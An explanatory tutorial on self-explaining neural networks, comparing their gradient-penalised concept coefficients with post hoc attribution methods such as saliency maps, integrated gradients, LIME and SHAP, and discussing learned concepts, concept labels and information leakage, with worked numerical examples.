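# Self-explaining neural networks with a gradient penalty: how to build them, test them and compare them with post hoc explanation

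## Linear coefficients, black boxes and two ways to explain a prediction

A self-explaining neural network (SENN) makes each prediction by adding up a few terms, which also serve as the explanation. Each term is a concept multiplied by a coefficient. The concept is a number for how strongly something is present in the input, and a second network computes the coefficient for each input. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) introduced this design, along with a training penalty that encourages the coefficients to behave like those of a linear model near each input. It is more common to train a network only for prediction and explain its outputs afterwards with a separate procedure.

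### What a linear model offers its reader

A linear model has the form f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀. The x's are the input features, the θ's are coefficients that stay the same for every input after training, and θ₀ is a constant. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons for calling such a model interpretable. Its features are measured quantities, such as age or a blood value, so a reader knows what each x stands for. The sign and size of each coefficient show whether its feature pushes the prediction up or down and by how much. The terms are only added together, so a reader can study one without knowing the values of the others.

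Such a model provides two quantities that are easy to confuse, sensitivities and contributions. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of the capital that two investments yield after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. One more dollar in x₁ adds 1.05 dollars, and one more in x₂ adds 10. These are sensitivities, which measure how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly. An investor needs them to decide where to put the next dollar. Now suppose the investor puts 100,000 dollars into x₁ and 1,000 into x₂. Then x₁ accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and x₂ for 10,000. These are contributions, calculated as coefficient times feature, and they show how much of the final capital came from each investment.

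An ordinary neural network loses most of this. It passes weighted sums through a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a very small network with two features and two such units:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

At the input (3, 1), the output is 4, and a small increase in x₁ raises it at a rate of 2. At (1, 3), the output is 2, and a small increase in x₁ lowers it at a rate of 1. So x₁ has no single coefficient for the whole model, and even the sign of its effect changes. The effects of x₁ and x₂ also no longer add separately. We can move from (0, 0), where the output is 0, to (3, 1) by changing one feature at a time. If x₁ changes first, the output rises to 6, and changing x₂ then lowers it to 4. If x₂ changes first, the output rises to 1, and changing x₁ then raises it to 4. Depending on the order,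 x₁ contributes 6 or 3, and x₂ contributes −2 or +1.

Anyone can still trace all this by hand with two features, but not with millions of weights. Pixel inputs add a further difficulty, because a single pixel means little to a person. A model trained only to predict, with no part designed for people to read, is usually called a black box.

### Gradients and Jacobians

The gradient of f at an input lists how sensitive f is to each feature at that input. In the small network, this gradient is (2, −2) at (3, 1) and (−1, 1) at (1, 3). In a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients at every input. That is why Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call gradients "a natural analog of the model coefficients" for a deep network, and why many explanation methods start with them.

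A function with several outputs has one gradient per output, and these gradients form the rows of a table called the Jacobian. Suppose a model first computes two concepts, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁x₂. At (3, 1), the rows of the Jacobian are (1, 1) for h₁ and (1, 3) for h₂. If the prediction is 2h₁ + 5h₂, then by the chain rule its gradient with respect to the raw features is 2·(1, 1) + 5·(1, 3) = (7, 17). The Jacobian thus converts coefficients on concepts into sensitivities to raw features, and the gradient penalty of a SENN depends on this conversion.

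### Explaining a black box after training

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a trained model. Some procedures use the gradient, and others alter the input and record how the output changes.

Saliency maps are the simplest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the linear case, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. Near a given image, a linear (first-order Taylor) approximation of the network has the gradient as its weights, so their map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel. Computing it takes a single backward pass. Because the absolute value removes the sign, the map doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, so Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison.

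Gradient times input keeps the sign of each gradient and multiplies it by the feature's value, which turns a sensitivity into a contribution. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) derives the method from the same Taylor approximation, with an all-zero input as the point of comparison. Ancona and colleagues show that, for networks that use only ReLUs, the method also gives the same result as a basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards from layer to layer.

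Integrated gradients fix a defect of both methods. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives x an attribution of zero, although x is the only feature and the output has risen by 1. Their method averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average is ½ and the difference is 2, so x receives 1. In general, the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. The method requires 20 to 300 calls to the network.

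Occlusion needs no gradient. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability dropped sharply, and if the dog's ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". Ancona and colleagues set one feature at a time to zero and measure the drop in the output. They found that on images the result depends strongly on the patch size.

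*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which switches parts of the input on and off (words in a text, patches in an image) and runs the black box on many of these altered copies. LIME then fits a linear model with few non-zero weights to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's weights are the explanation, and they must have local fidelity, meaning that the linear model agrees with the black box near that input. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

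SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines a feature's SHAP value as the change in the model's expected output when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features. The number of orders grows factorially with the number of features, so Kernel SHAP estimates these averages with a regression like LIME's but with weights derived for this purpose. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean, so a feature at its mean gets zero however large its coefficient.

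The small network shows how much the results of these methods can differ. The table lists all six, calculated by hand at the input (3, 1), where the output is 4. Zero stands for an absent feature.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 2 | 2 | absolute values of the gradient (2, −2) |
| Gradient times input | 6 | −2 | 3 × 2 and 1 × (−2) |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | −2 | the gradient is constant on the line from (0, 0) |
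| Occlusion | 3 | −2 | 4 − f(0, 1) and 4 − f(3, 0) |
| SHAP | 4.5 | −0.5 | averages of 6 and 3, and of −2 and +1 |
| LIME | 4 | −1 | linear fit to the four on/off versions, weighted 1, ½, ½ and ¼ by closeness |

The arithmetic in every row is correct. By the saliency values, x₂ matters as much as x₁, but by the SHAP values it hardly matters. The two occlusion scores add up to 1, not 4. LIME's weights and the constant in its fit (about 1.33) give 4.33 at the input being explained, which doesn't match the model's output. Lundberg and Lee identified this mismatch as a general problem with LIME, whose weighting is chosen by rule of thumb. Theirs is the one weighting that reproduces the model's output exactly and meets two further conditions. The Shapley value is not necessarily the right answer to every question, though. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), integrated gradients give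 all the credit to x₁ while the Shapley value splits it equally, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

### Building the explanation into the model

The model used none of the numbers in the table to produce the output of 4. *Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) makes this its main criticism of post hoc explanations, which it describes as "never the basis for the predictions". The alternative is a model that has to use its explanation to compute its prediction.

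Statisticians had such models well before deep learning. A varying-coefficient model keeps the linear form but lets each coefficient change smoothly with another variable, as the effect of a drug dose might change with the patient's age. Fan and Zhang (1999) credit Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu (1991) and Hastie and Tibshirani (1993) with the first full exploration of the idea. In the model's simplest form, the prediction is β₀ + Σ xᵢβᵢ(rᵢ), where rᵢ is the variable that modifies the effect of xᵢ. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) point out in *Interpretability and Explainability* that the coefficients differ from one data point to the next, so they explain single predictions and not the model as a whole.

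Contextual explanation networks replace the smooth functions with a neural network. In one task, Al-Shedivat and colleagues classify households as poor or not poor. The network takes a satellite image of the area and outputs the weights of a linear model, which then makes the prediction from survey data. The linear model can therefore weigh the same survey answer differently in a city and in the countryside. They warn that a network with complete freedom over the weights may generate unstable, overfitted local models. One of their remedies is to have the network assemble each linear model from a shared dictionary of sparse ones.

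For text, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together: a generator that selects a few words and an encoder that predicts from those words alone. The training objective penalized every selected word and every break between fragments, and training used no examples of the words a person would pick. On beer reviews, 96% of the words selected for a beer's appearance came from sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance, compared with 81% for a baseline that used attention weights. The method finds the evidence well, but the encoder is still a black box. As Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola remark, the reader learns which part of the text the model used but not how the model used it.

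A SENN is closest to the contextual networks. According to Marcinkevičs and Vogt, it differs in that it uses the same input for both the features and the coefficients, and its features may be learned concepts instead of raw measurements. This makes the model very flexible. But Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that if nothing restrains the coefficients, the model is "surely no more interpretable" than any other deep network, because the complexity has merely moved into the network that computes them. SENNs therefore use a gradient penalty to restrain the coefficients.

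They set three demands for explanations of either sort. Explicitness means that a person can understand the explanation at once. Faithfulness means that the scores it assigns to features match how much those features matter to the model. Stability means that similar inputs receive similar explanations. These demands can conflict. In the small network, the inputs (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) are nearly identical, yet the gradient is (2, −2) at one and (−1, 1) at the other, so any faithful account of the sensitivities must change sharply between them. A stable explanation of this network would be wrong, and having both properties requires training a different, smoother network. A training penalty can change the model in this way, but a post hoc method cannot.

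SENN is now one of many designs for self-explaining networks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts networks with built-in explanations into five families, according to whether they explain predictions through feature attributions, readable mathematical functions, human-understandable concepts, comparisons with prototypical cases, or logical rules. It places SENN in the attribution family, among models with generalised coefficients, and singles it out for tying those coefficients to the gradient. According to the survey, later models that adopted SENN's form mostly dropped that constraint. A SENN that learns its concepts also clearly resembles models in the concept family.

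A SENN uses its coefficients to compute its prediction, whereas a post hoc explanation plays no part in the prediction it explains. This does not guarantee that the coefficients show what would happen if the input changed, that they hold for the next similar input, or that a doctor or loan officer can use them. The model may also predict less accurately than a black box. Does the built-in route explain better, and in which of these senses?

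## Choosing the concepts, the coefficient network and the sum

Building a SENN requires choosing a concept encoder to compute the concepts, a coefficient network to compute their coefficients, and an aggregator to combine the two into a prediction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola derive these parts by generalizing a linear model step by step. Their code, released as *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, keeps the three parts in separate files, so a builder can replace one without changing the others.

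### From a linear model to a SENN

The first step lets the coefficients of a linear model depend on the input, which gives f(x) = θ₁(x)x₁ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ, with a deep network computing all the θ's. (The formula omits the constant term.)

Once coefficients depend on the input, a coefficient may no longer equal the rate at which the output changes with its feature. For example, f(x) = x³ can be written as θ(x)x, with θ(x) = x². At x = 2, the coefficient is 4 and the contribution is 4 × 2 = 8, which matches the output. But a small increase in x raises the output at a rate of 12, three times the coefficient. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore want the gradient of f to stay close to θ(x₀) near any input x₀, and they use the gradient penalty during training to bring the two closer.

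The second step replaces raw features with concepts, which gives f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x). The model should then behave like a linear model in the concepts rather than in the pixels. The third step replaces the plain sum with a more general aggregator g.

Suppose a digit classifier computes a score for the digit 7 from three concepts:

| Concept | h(x) | θ(x) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
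| Diagonal stroke | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Closed loop | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Horizontal bar | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Score | | | 1.7 |

The loop has a larger coefficient than the bar, ignoring the sign, but it contributes less because the image contains hardly any loop. The network computes the coefficients afresh for every image, so they may change when a loop appears. We therefore can't conclude that a full loop, with a concept value of 1.0, would have lowered the score by 0.9.

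### The definition and its five properties

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define a self-explaining prediction model as a function of the form

f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x))

with the five properties in the table. When a neural network computes θ, the model is a SENN. Its explanation for an input is the list of pairs (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)).

| Property | Requirement | What it forbids | What secures it |
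|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | g is monotone and completely additively separable | interactions between terms | architecture |
| P2 | g never falls when a term θᵢhᵢ rises | positive terms that lower the prediction | architecture |
| P3 | h locally bounds the changes in θ | coefficients that jump while the concepts barely move | training |
| P4 | each hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of x | concepts that nobody can read | judgement |
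| P5 | k is small | explanations too long to take in | architecture fixes k, judgement picks it |

"Completely additively separable" means that g is a sum of separate functions, one for each term. A product or maximum of several terms is not separable, because the effect of one term depends on the others. A weighted sum with positive weights is separable, but the coefficient network can include those weights in its coefficients, so a plain sum is just as expressive. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a plain sum in all their experiments.

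P3 requires that every input x₀ have a neighbourhood and a number L such that ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ for all x in that neighbourhood. If L is 2 and the concepts move from (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), a distance of 0.1, the coefficients may move by at most 0.2. L can differ between regions because real data often lie on irregular surfaces, and a single bound for every region might be too strict.

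When the concepts are the raw features, P3 as written rules out very little. An ordinary ReLU network already satisfies it for some L, possibly a huge one, so readers need to know how small L is. With only a few concepts, P3 is much stricter, because two neighbouring images with the same concept values must have the same coefficients, however much their pixels differ. This rules out a model that P1, P2 and P5 allow, in which a single concept equals 1 for every input and the coefficient network does all the predicting. But P3 constrains only the coefficients. If a tiny change to the image makes the concepts jump, the coefficients may jump too, which an attacker could exploit. Training doesn't guarantee P3 either, since the penalty only encourages it.

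Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave P4 and P5 to the application. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, give P4 a more definite meaning. They call a function interpretable to a user if the user reaches the same results as the function when given the same inputs translated into familiar terms. By that standard a model can be interpretable to a radiologist but not to the patient, so the builder must specify who will read the explanation before anyone can check P4.

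Their account also gives a reason for P5. Checking by brute force that a user and a model always agree requires going through every combination of inputs. A picture of 10 × 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, while five yes-or-no concepts have 32. But checking only the concept combinations is enough only if the rest of the input adds nothing to the prediction once the concepts are known. A SENN does not generally meet this condition, since its coefficient network also takes in the whole input. Two images with identical concepts can therefore receive different predictions, unless they are close together and P3 holds exactly.

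### More than two classes

A classifier for several classes needs one coefficient per concept and class. θ(x) then becomes a table with a row for each concept and a column for each class. Here is the same image with two more digits as candidates:

| Concept | h(x) | θ for 7 | θ for 1 | θ for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Closed loop | 0.1 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
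| Horizontal bar | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Score | | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities of 0.67, 0.20 and 0.12. The contributions add up to the score, not the probability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the column of the predicted class, in this case 7, as the explanation.

A single column can be misleading. Adding 1 to all three coefficients for the diagonal stroke raises every score by 0.8 and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it increases the stroke's contribution to the 7 from 1.6 to 2.4. The differences between columns stay the same after this change. Compared with the 1, the 7 gains 0.8 from the diagonal stroke, loses 0.1 from the loop and gains 0.5 from the bar, which adds up to the 1.2-point difference between their scores. Comparing columns also shows why the model chose a 7 and not a 1, which is a more natural question.

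### How large to make each network

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give the layer sizes for tabular data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The tabular data are COMPAS, which holds criminal-risk scores, and several benchmark sets from the UCI repository. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 of small colour photographs, each in ten classes. The letter c stands for the number of concepts.

| Data | Concept encoder | Coefficient network |
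|---|---|---|
| Tables | none, the features are the concepts | fully connected layers of 10, 5, 5 and 1 units |
| MNIST | convolutional layers with 10 and 20 filters, then c outputs | convolutional layers with 10 and 20 filters, then c × 10 outputs |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional layers with 10 and 20 filters, then c outputs | convolutional layers with 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 filters, then fully connected layers of 256, 128 and c × 10 units |

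The 1 in the first row is presumably the number of coefficients per feature, because the sum needs one for every feature. On MNIST the two networks differ only in their last layer. With five concepts, the encoder outputs 5 numbers and the coefficient network outputs 50. On CIFAR-10 the difference is much greater.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made the coefficient network the larger one so that the model would stay powerful even with trivial concepts. When the input is a table and the concepts are its columns, all the flexibility has to come from the coefficients. The drawback is that an explanation shows that the diagonal stroke had a coefficient of 2.0 in this image, but not how the network computed that value.

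### Four sources of concepts

Raw features work well as concepts when there are few of them and each one means something, as in a table of blood values. Single pixels make poor concepts because explanations built on them tend to be noisy and can change after a constant shift in brightness or a change too small to see.

Expert features are the best choice where they exist. Doctors who examine tissue for cancer look at its ruggedness, irregularity and elongation, and a program that measures these properties can serve as the concept encoder without any training. A simpler encoder sums the raw inputs within groups, such as the regions of an image.

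Prototypes are reference examples. The concept hᵢ(x) = ‖x − zᵢ‖ is the distance from the input to the prototype zᵢ. With concepts of this kind, nearest-neighbour classifiers fit the definition of a self-explaining model. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the input becomes less similar, so a negative coefficient means that resemblance to the prototype counts in favour of the class.

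The remaining option is to learn the concepts from data along with the rest of the model. This doesn't require an expert, but it causes most of the problems.

### Learning concepts with an autoencoder

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three requirements for learned concepts. Fidelity means the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input. Diversity means a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to represent an input. Grounding means a person can understand each concept immediately.

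For fidelity they train the encoder as part of an autoencoder. A second network, the decoder, takes the concept values and tries to rebuild the input from them. With an MNIST image and five concepts, 784 pixel values go in, 5 numbers come out, and the decoder has to produce 784 pixel values again. The full training loss is

L_y(f(x), y) + λ·L_θ(f) + ξ·L_h(x, x̂), where L_θ(f) = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

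L_y is the prediction error for the true label y. L_θ is the gradient penalty, where ∇ₓf(x) is the model's true gradient and Jₕ(x) is the Jacobian of the concepts. L_h measures how far the rebuilt input x̂ is from x. λ and ξ weight the two added terms, and all parts of the model train together.

The method relies on sparsity to keep the concepts diverse, which means that only a few concepts are active for any one input. A common way to get sparsity is to penalise the sum of the absolute concept values, which is 1.4 for h = (0.8, 0.1, 0.5). But the published loss contains no such term. In its formula ξ is the weight of the reconstruction error, while in the appendix ξ is the strength of the sparsity and is set to 0.00002. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks: A review with extensions*, a reproduction, uses two separate weights, with sample settings of 1 for the concept loss and 0.00002 for sparsity.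 A builder should also use separate weights, because with a weight of 0.00002 on the reconstruction error, the decoder would probably have little influence on the concepts.

Learned concepts also lack a natural scale. If a concept doubles everywhere and its coefficient halves, or if both change sign, the contribution and the prediction stay the same. Readers can therefore compare contributions across learned concepts but should not compare bare coefficients unless the builder has fixed the range of every concept, for instance between 0 and 1.

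After training, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ground each concept by showing the reader the few examples that activate it most. The reader has to work out what the examples share. In their MNIST model, one concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in 7s, and another for stylised 2s. On CIFAR-10, the concepts mainly picked up conspicuous colours and patterns, such as stripes. When the model mistook a deer for a ship, the explanation showed that a concept for blue backgrounds had counted against "deer". This is useful to someone looking for errors in the model, although the concept describes the background rather than the deer.

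They mention two other ways to name a concept, which they left for later work. One is to generate an artificial input that activates only that concept, and the other is to look at the filters in the encoder.

Top examples can support a name without confirming it. For Barbiero and colleagues, a concept pairs a description with exactly the objects that fit it. Looking at the top examples only goes from objects to a description, but the other direction is easy to check. After naming a concept "diagonal stroke", the builder can gather images with and without diagonal strokes and see whether the concept's value is high for the first group and low for the second.

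### Why learned concepts often mean little

The reproduction found that a SENN "rarely generates good explanations". This is unsurprising because no term in the loss measures whether the concepts are meaningful. The reconstruction error falls fastest when the concepts capture whatever accounts for the most pixels, which may be the thickness of a stroke or the colour of the sky.

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, a blog post that proposes a variant called VaeSENN, traces the problem to the autoencoder and names three faults. First, the latent space (the space of possible concept values) can have gaps, so that a small step in it leads to values that match no real image. Second, the concepts can carry information irrelevant to the task, such as the slant of the handwriting. Third, the concepts can be entangled, meaning that one concept mixes several factors or several concepts share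 one factor, because an autoencoder has no built-in tendency to separate them.

VaeSENN uses a variational autoencoder, which encodes an image as a normal distribution for each concept, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The decoder has to rebuild the image from values drawn at random from these distributions. An added penalty grows as each distribution departs from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one concept, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and about 6.3 for a narrow, distant distribution with μ = 3 and σ = 0.1. The penalty therefore makes the distributions for different images wider and closer together, which closes the gaps between them. β-VAE multiplies this penalty by a number β. Since the concepts are independent of one another in the target distribution, a higher β should also make the learned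 concepts more independent.

To deal with irrelevant content, VaeSENN trains two of these autoencoders in turn. The first decoder also receives the correct label, so its encoder only needs to capture features that the label doesn't determine, such as slant or thickness. The post calls these styles. The second decoder receives the styles, so its encoder can mainly capture what distinguishes the classes. The second encoder supplies the SENN's concepts.

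VaeSENN was about as accurate as a plain SENN on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST its concept space was visibly smoother, and images decoded from slightly disturbed concept values looked more like digits. But according to the post, it had no clear advantage in diversity. The evidence consists of plots and decoded images, with no test of whether people could name the concepts. A smooth space makes concepts easier to explore, but people may still not recognise what they stand for.

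The reproduction's own remedy is DiSENN, a disentangled SENN that also replaces the autoencoder with a β-VAE. Its sample settings train the β-VAE alone for one epoch (one pass through the data) with β = 1, then train the whole model with β = 4. According to *A review with extensions*, this improves the explanations. Like VaeSENN, though, DiSENN relies on independence as a substitute for meaning. Slant and thickness, for example, may be independent of each other without helping a reader understand why a digit is a 7.

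Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *C-SENN*, used larger images, photographs of traffic from the driver's point of view. The original SENN couldn't run on them because its decoder needs too many parameters and its gradient penalty needs the derivative of every concept with respect to every pixel. Their earlier model, M-SENN, had replaced the decoder with a small network that predicts whether a set of concepts and a set of image features come from the same picture, and had computed the penalty with respect to an object detector's internal features instead of the pixels. M-SENN ran, but its concepts responded to large, vague areas of the image.

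C-SENN adds two losses from contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing examples. The first makes concept values more similar for images with the same correct driving action and less similar for images with different ones. The second compares each image with a copy in which noise covers everything outside the detected objects. It encourages each concept's values to correlate across the two versions and to be uncorrelated with those of other concepts. If Rⱼₖ is the correlation between concept j in one version and concept k in the other, this loss adds up (1 − Rⱼⱼ)² for each concept and a smaller multiple of Rⱼₖ² for each pair of different concepts.

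C-SENN had to choose whether to go forward, stop, turn right or turn left. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.618. M-SENN scored 0.539 and a network without concepts scored 0.367. A model trained on 21 human concept labels, such as "green light", scored 0.610. Because the scores are reported without any measure of spread, this is too close to C-SENN's score to rank the two models.

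Some of C-SENN's concepts focused on traffic signals, but others responded to the right-hand side or the foot of every object. Its 21 learned concepts had little correlation with the 21 human ones. Sawada and Nakamura see this as a chance to discover new insights. It could equally mean that the model relies on regularities that people have no words for, in which case P4 fails. The improvement in F1 doesn't show which interpretation is right, because accurate predictions don't require readable concepts. Accuracy was also a weak point of the first SENNs, according to *Q-SENN*, a later variant for more complex images.

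### Concepts with labels

The direct way to give a concept a meaning is to train it on labels. Koh and colleagues did this in 2020 with the concept bottleneck model. Its encoder learns to predict concepts that people have marked in the training images, such as a bird's wing colour. A second part, usually linear, predicts the class from those concepts. Unlike a SENN, the standard model has fixed coefficients. A builder who has labels can still train a SENN's concept encoder on them instead of on the reconstruction error.

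Labels are expensive, so many recent models get them from a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares such models with one trained on expert labels. It scores each concept by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 when every image that has the concept is ranked above every image that lacks it.

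The task was to predict gender from 39 concepts in photographs of celebrities. Three published designs with machine-made labels reached F1 scores between 0.97 and 0.99, slightly above the 0.95 of the model with expert labels. However, their concepts scored only 0.32 to 0.41, compared with 0.75 with expert labels. The stated reasons for the predictions were therefore often wrong, which the F1 scores alone would not have shown.

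Label quality makes a large difference. On bird photographs, labels from the model Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90 when compared with the experts' labels. Concepts trained on them scored 0.79, while concepts from two designs that used CLIP, an older vision-language model, scored 0.25. Debole and colleagues left out larger vision-language models because of their cost, and current ones would probably produce better labels. Every builder still has to measure the gap between good predictions and good concepts.

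Concepts can be learned with expert labels for only a small share of the images. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) had expert labels for as little as 1% of them. Their method places all the images in the internal space of a vision-language model, where similar images lie close together, and estimates each missing label from the labelled images nearby. The resulting concepts were more accurate than those of models that relied on a vision-language model alone. The method also estimates its own uncertainty, which helps decide which labels to request from the experts next. Debole and colleagues warn that concepts trained with no labels can be completely misaligned with human ones.

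In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) start from broad labels and use the trained model to find finer concepts. They train a model on a concept such as "contains vegetables", which it represents as a vector of many numbers. A sparse autoencoder then splits these vectors into features that are active for only some of the images and may correspond to "contains onions" or "contains carrots". As with a SENN, people name the new concepts from the examples that activate them most. Naming them is easier here because the broad label already narrows what the examples can have in common. A user study suggested that people could interpret many of these concepts.

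### Information that leaks through the concepts

A learned concept can match its label every time and still carry information beyond what its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task whose label is 1 if at least one of two yes-or-no concepts is present. Suppose the learned value of the first concept is 0.9 when it is present, 0.3 when only the second is present and 0.1 when neither is. With a threshold of 0.5, the first concept is right every time. But when the first concept is absent, its value also shows whether the second is present, so that value alone determines the task label.

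The leakage score is the share of the uncertainty about the label that the learned concept removes, minus the share that the true concept removes. Negative differences count as zero. In the example, the learned concept removes all of the uncertainty and the true one removes 38%, so the score is 0.62. A second score applies the same idea to pairs of concepts.

Ordinary accuracy can fail to reveal any leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, and both predicted all the concepts and labels correctly. Then they replaced the learned concept values with the true ones, which should not reduce accuracy. One model lost no accuracy that leakage could explain, while the other lost 67 percentage points. They had trained the second model with much less weight on the concept labels.

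They name four causes: weak training on the concept labels, concept values that can hold more detail than the labels, an incomplete set of concepts, and a final part that cannot represent the true relation between concepts and label. A SENN that learns a few continuous concepts without concept labels is at risk from at least the first three. Both scores compare learned concepts with true ones, so a builder without concept labels can't calculate them.

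*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage isn't necessarily a fault, because real sets of concepts are almost always incomplete. If nobody has labelled "scales", a model restricted to the labelled concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles, and letting some extra information through restores its accuracy. The paper argues that users can still correct the model's concepts if training also minimises the prediction error with all concepts set to their true values. When important concepts are missing, a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions either.

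His argument is convincing for a user who mainly wants accurate predictions and the ability to correct them. It is less convincing when the explanation is supposed to account fully for the prediction, as in a SENN. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy. If a concept named "tumour grade" also encodes whether the cancer has spread, correcting the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

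A low leakage score doesn't prove that the concepts are good either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage for four designs trained on automatically discovered concepts, with one training run each. On leakage about the label, a standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and another design, ECBM, scored 0.002. But ECBM predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts, so the concepts don't have to carry extra information about the label.

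A SENN has a similar bypass. Its coefficient network takes in the whole image, so information about the label could pass through the coefficients even if the concepts are free of leakage. The bypass also complicates corrections to the concepts. If a user changes the loop concept of the digit from 0.1 to 0.9, the score falls from 1.7 to 0.9, but the coefficient of −1.0 still comes from the original image, in which the encoder found almost no loop.

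## What the gradient penalty does to the coefficients

The gradient penalty grows with the difference between the model's true gradient and the gradient it would have if its coefficients were fixed at their current values, so training pushes the two together. For a model that adds up its terms, a short calculation shows which changes in the coefficients raise the penalty.

### Deriving the penalty

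If the coefficients in the plain sum f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x) are constant, the output depends on x only through the concepts, and it changes with concept i at the rate θᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient is then ∇ₓf(x) = θᵀJₕ(x).

In a SENN the coefficients vary, but θ(x₀) should still be close to the derivative of f with respect to the concepts around x₀. This is hard to enforce directly, and sometimes no such derivative exists, because the output can change while every concept stays the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore put θ(x) in the derivative's place in the chain rule and measure how far the equation is from holding:

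L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

They call this a "proxy condition". Standard software can compute every part of it by automatic differentiation.

The product rule shows what the difference consists of. The sensitivity of f to feature j is

∂f/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ θᵢ(x)·∂hᵢ/∂xⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ(x)·∂θᵢ/∂xⱼ

The first sum is entry j of θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x), which the penalty subtracts. The second sum remains. If J_θ(x) is the Jacobian of the coefficients, then

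L_θ = ‖J_θ(x)ᵀh(x)‖

The penalty is thus the size of the part of the gradient that flows through the changing coefficients.

In the earlier example, the concepts were h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁x₂, and the fixed coefficients 2 and 5 gave a gradient of (7, 17) at (3, 1). If instead θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 2 + x₁, the coefficients at (3, 1) are the same, but the true gradient is (10, 17). This is because raising x₁ also raises θ₂ at a rate of 1, and θ₂ multiplies h₂, which is 3 at this point. The difference between the gradients is (3, 0), so the penalty is 3. Someone who used the explanation to predict the effect of x₁ would expect a rate of 7, but the actual rate is 10.

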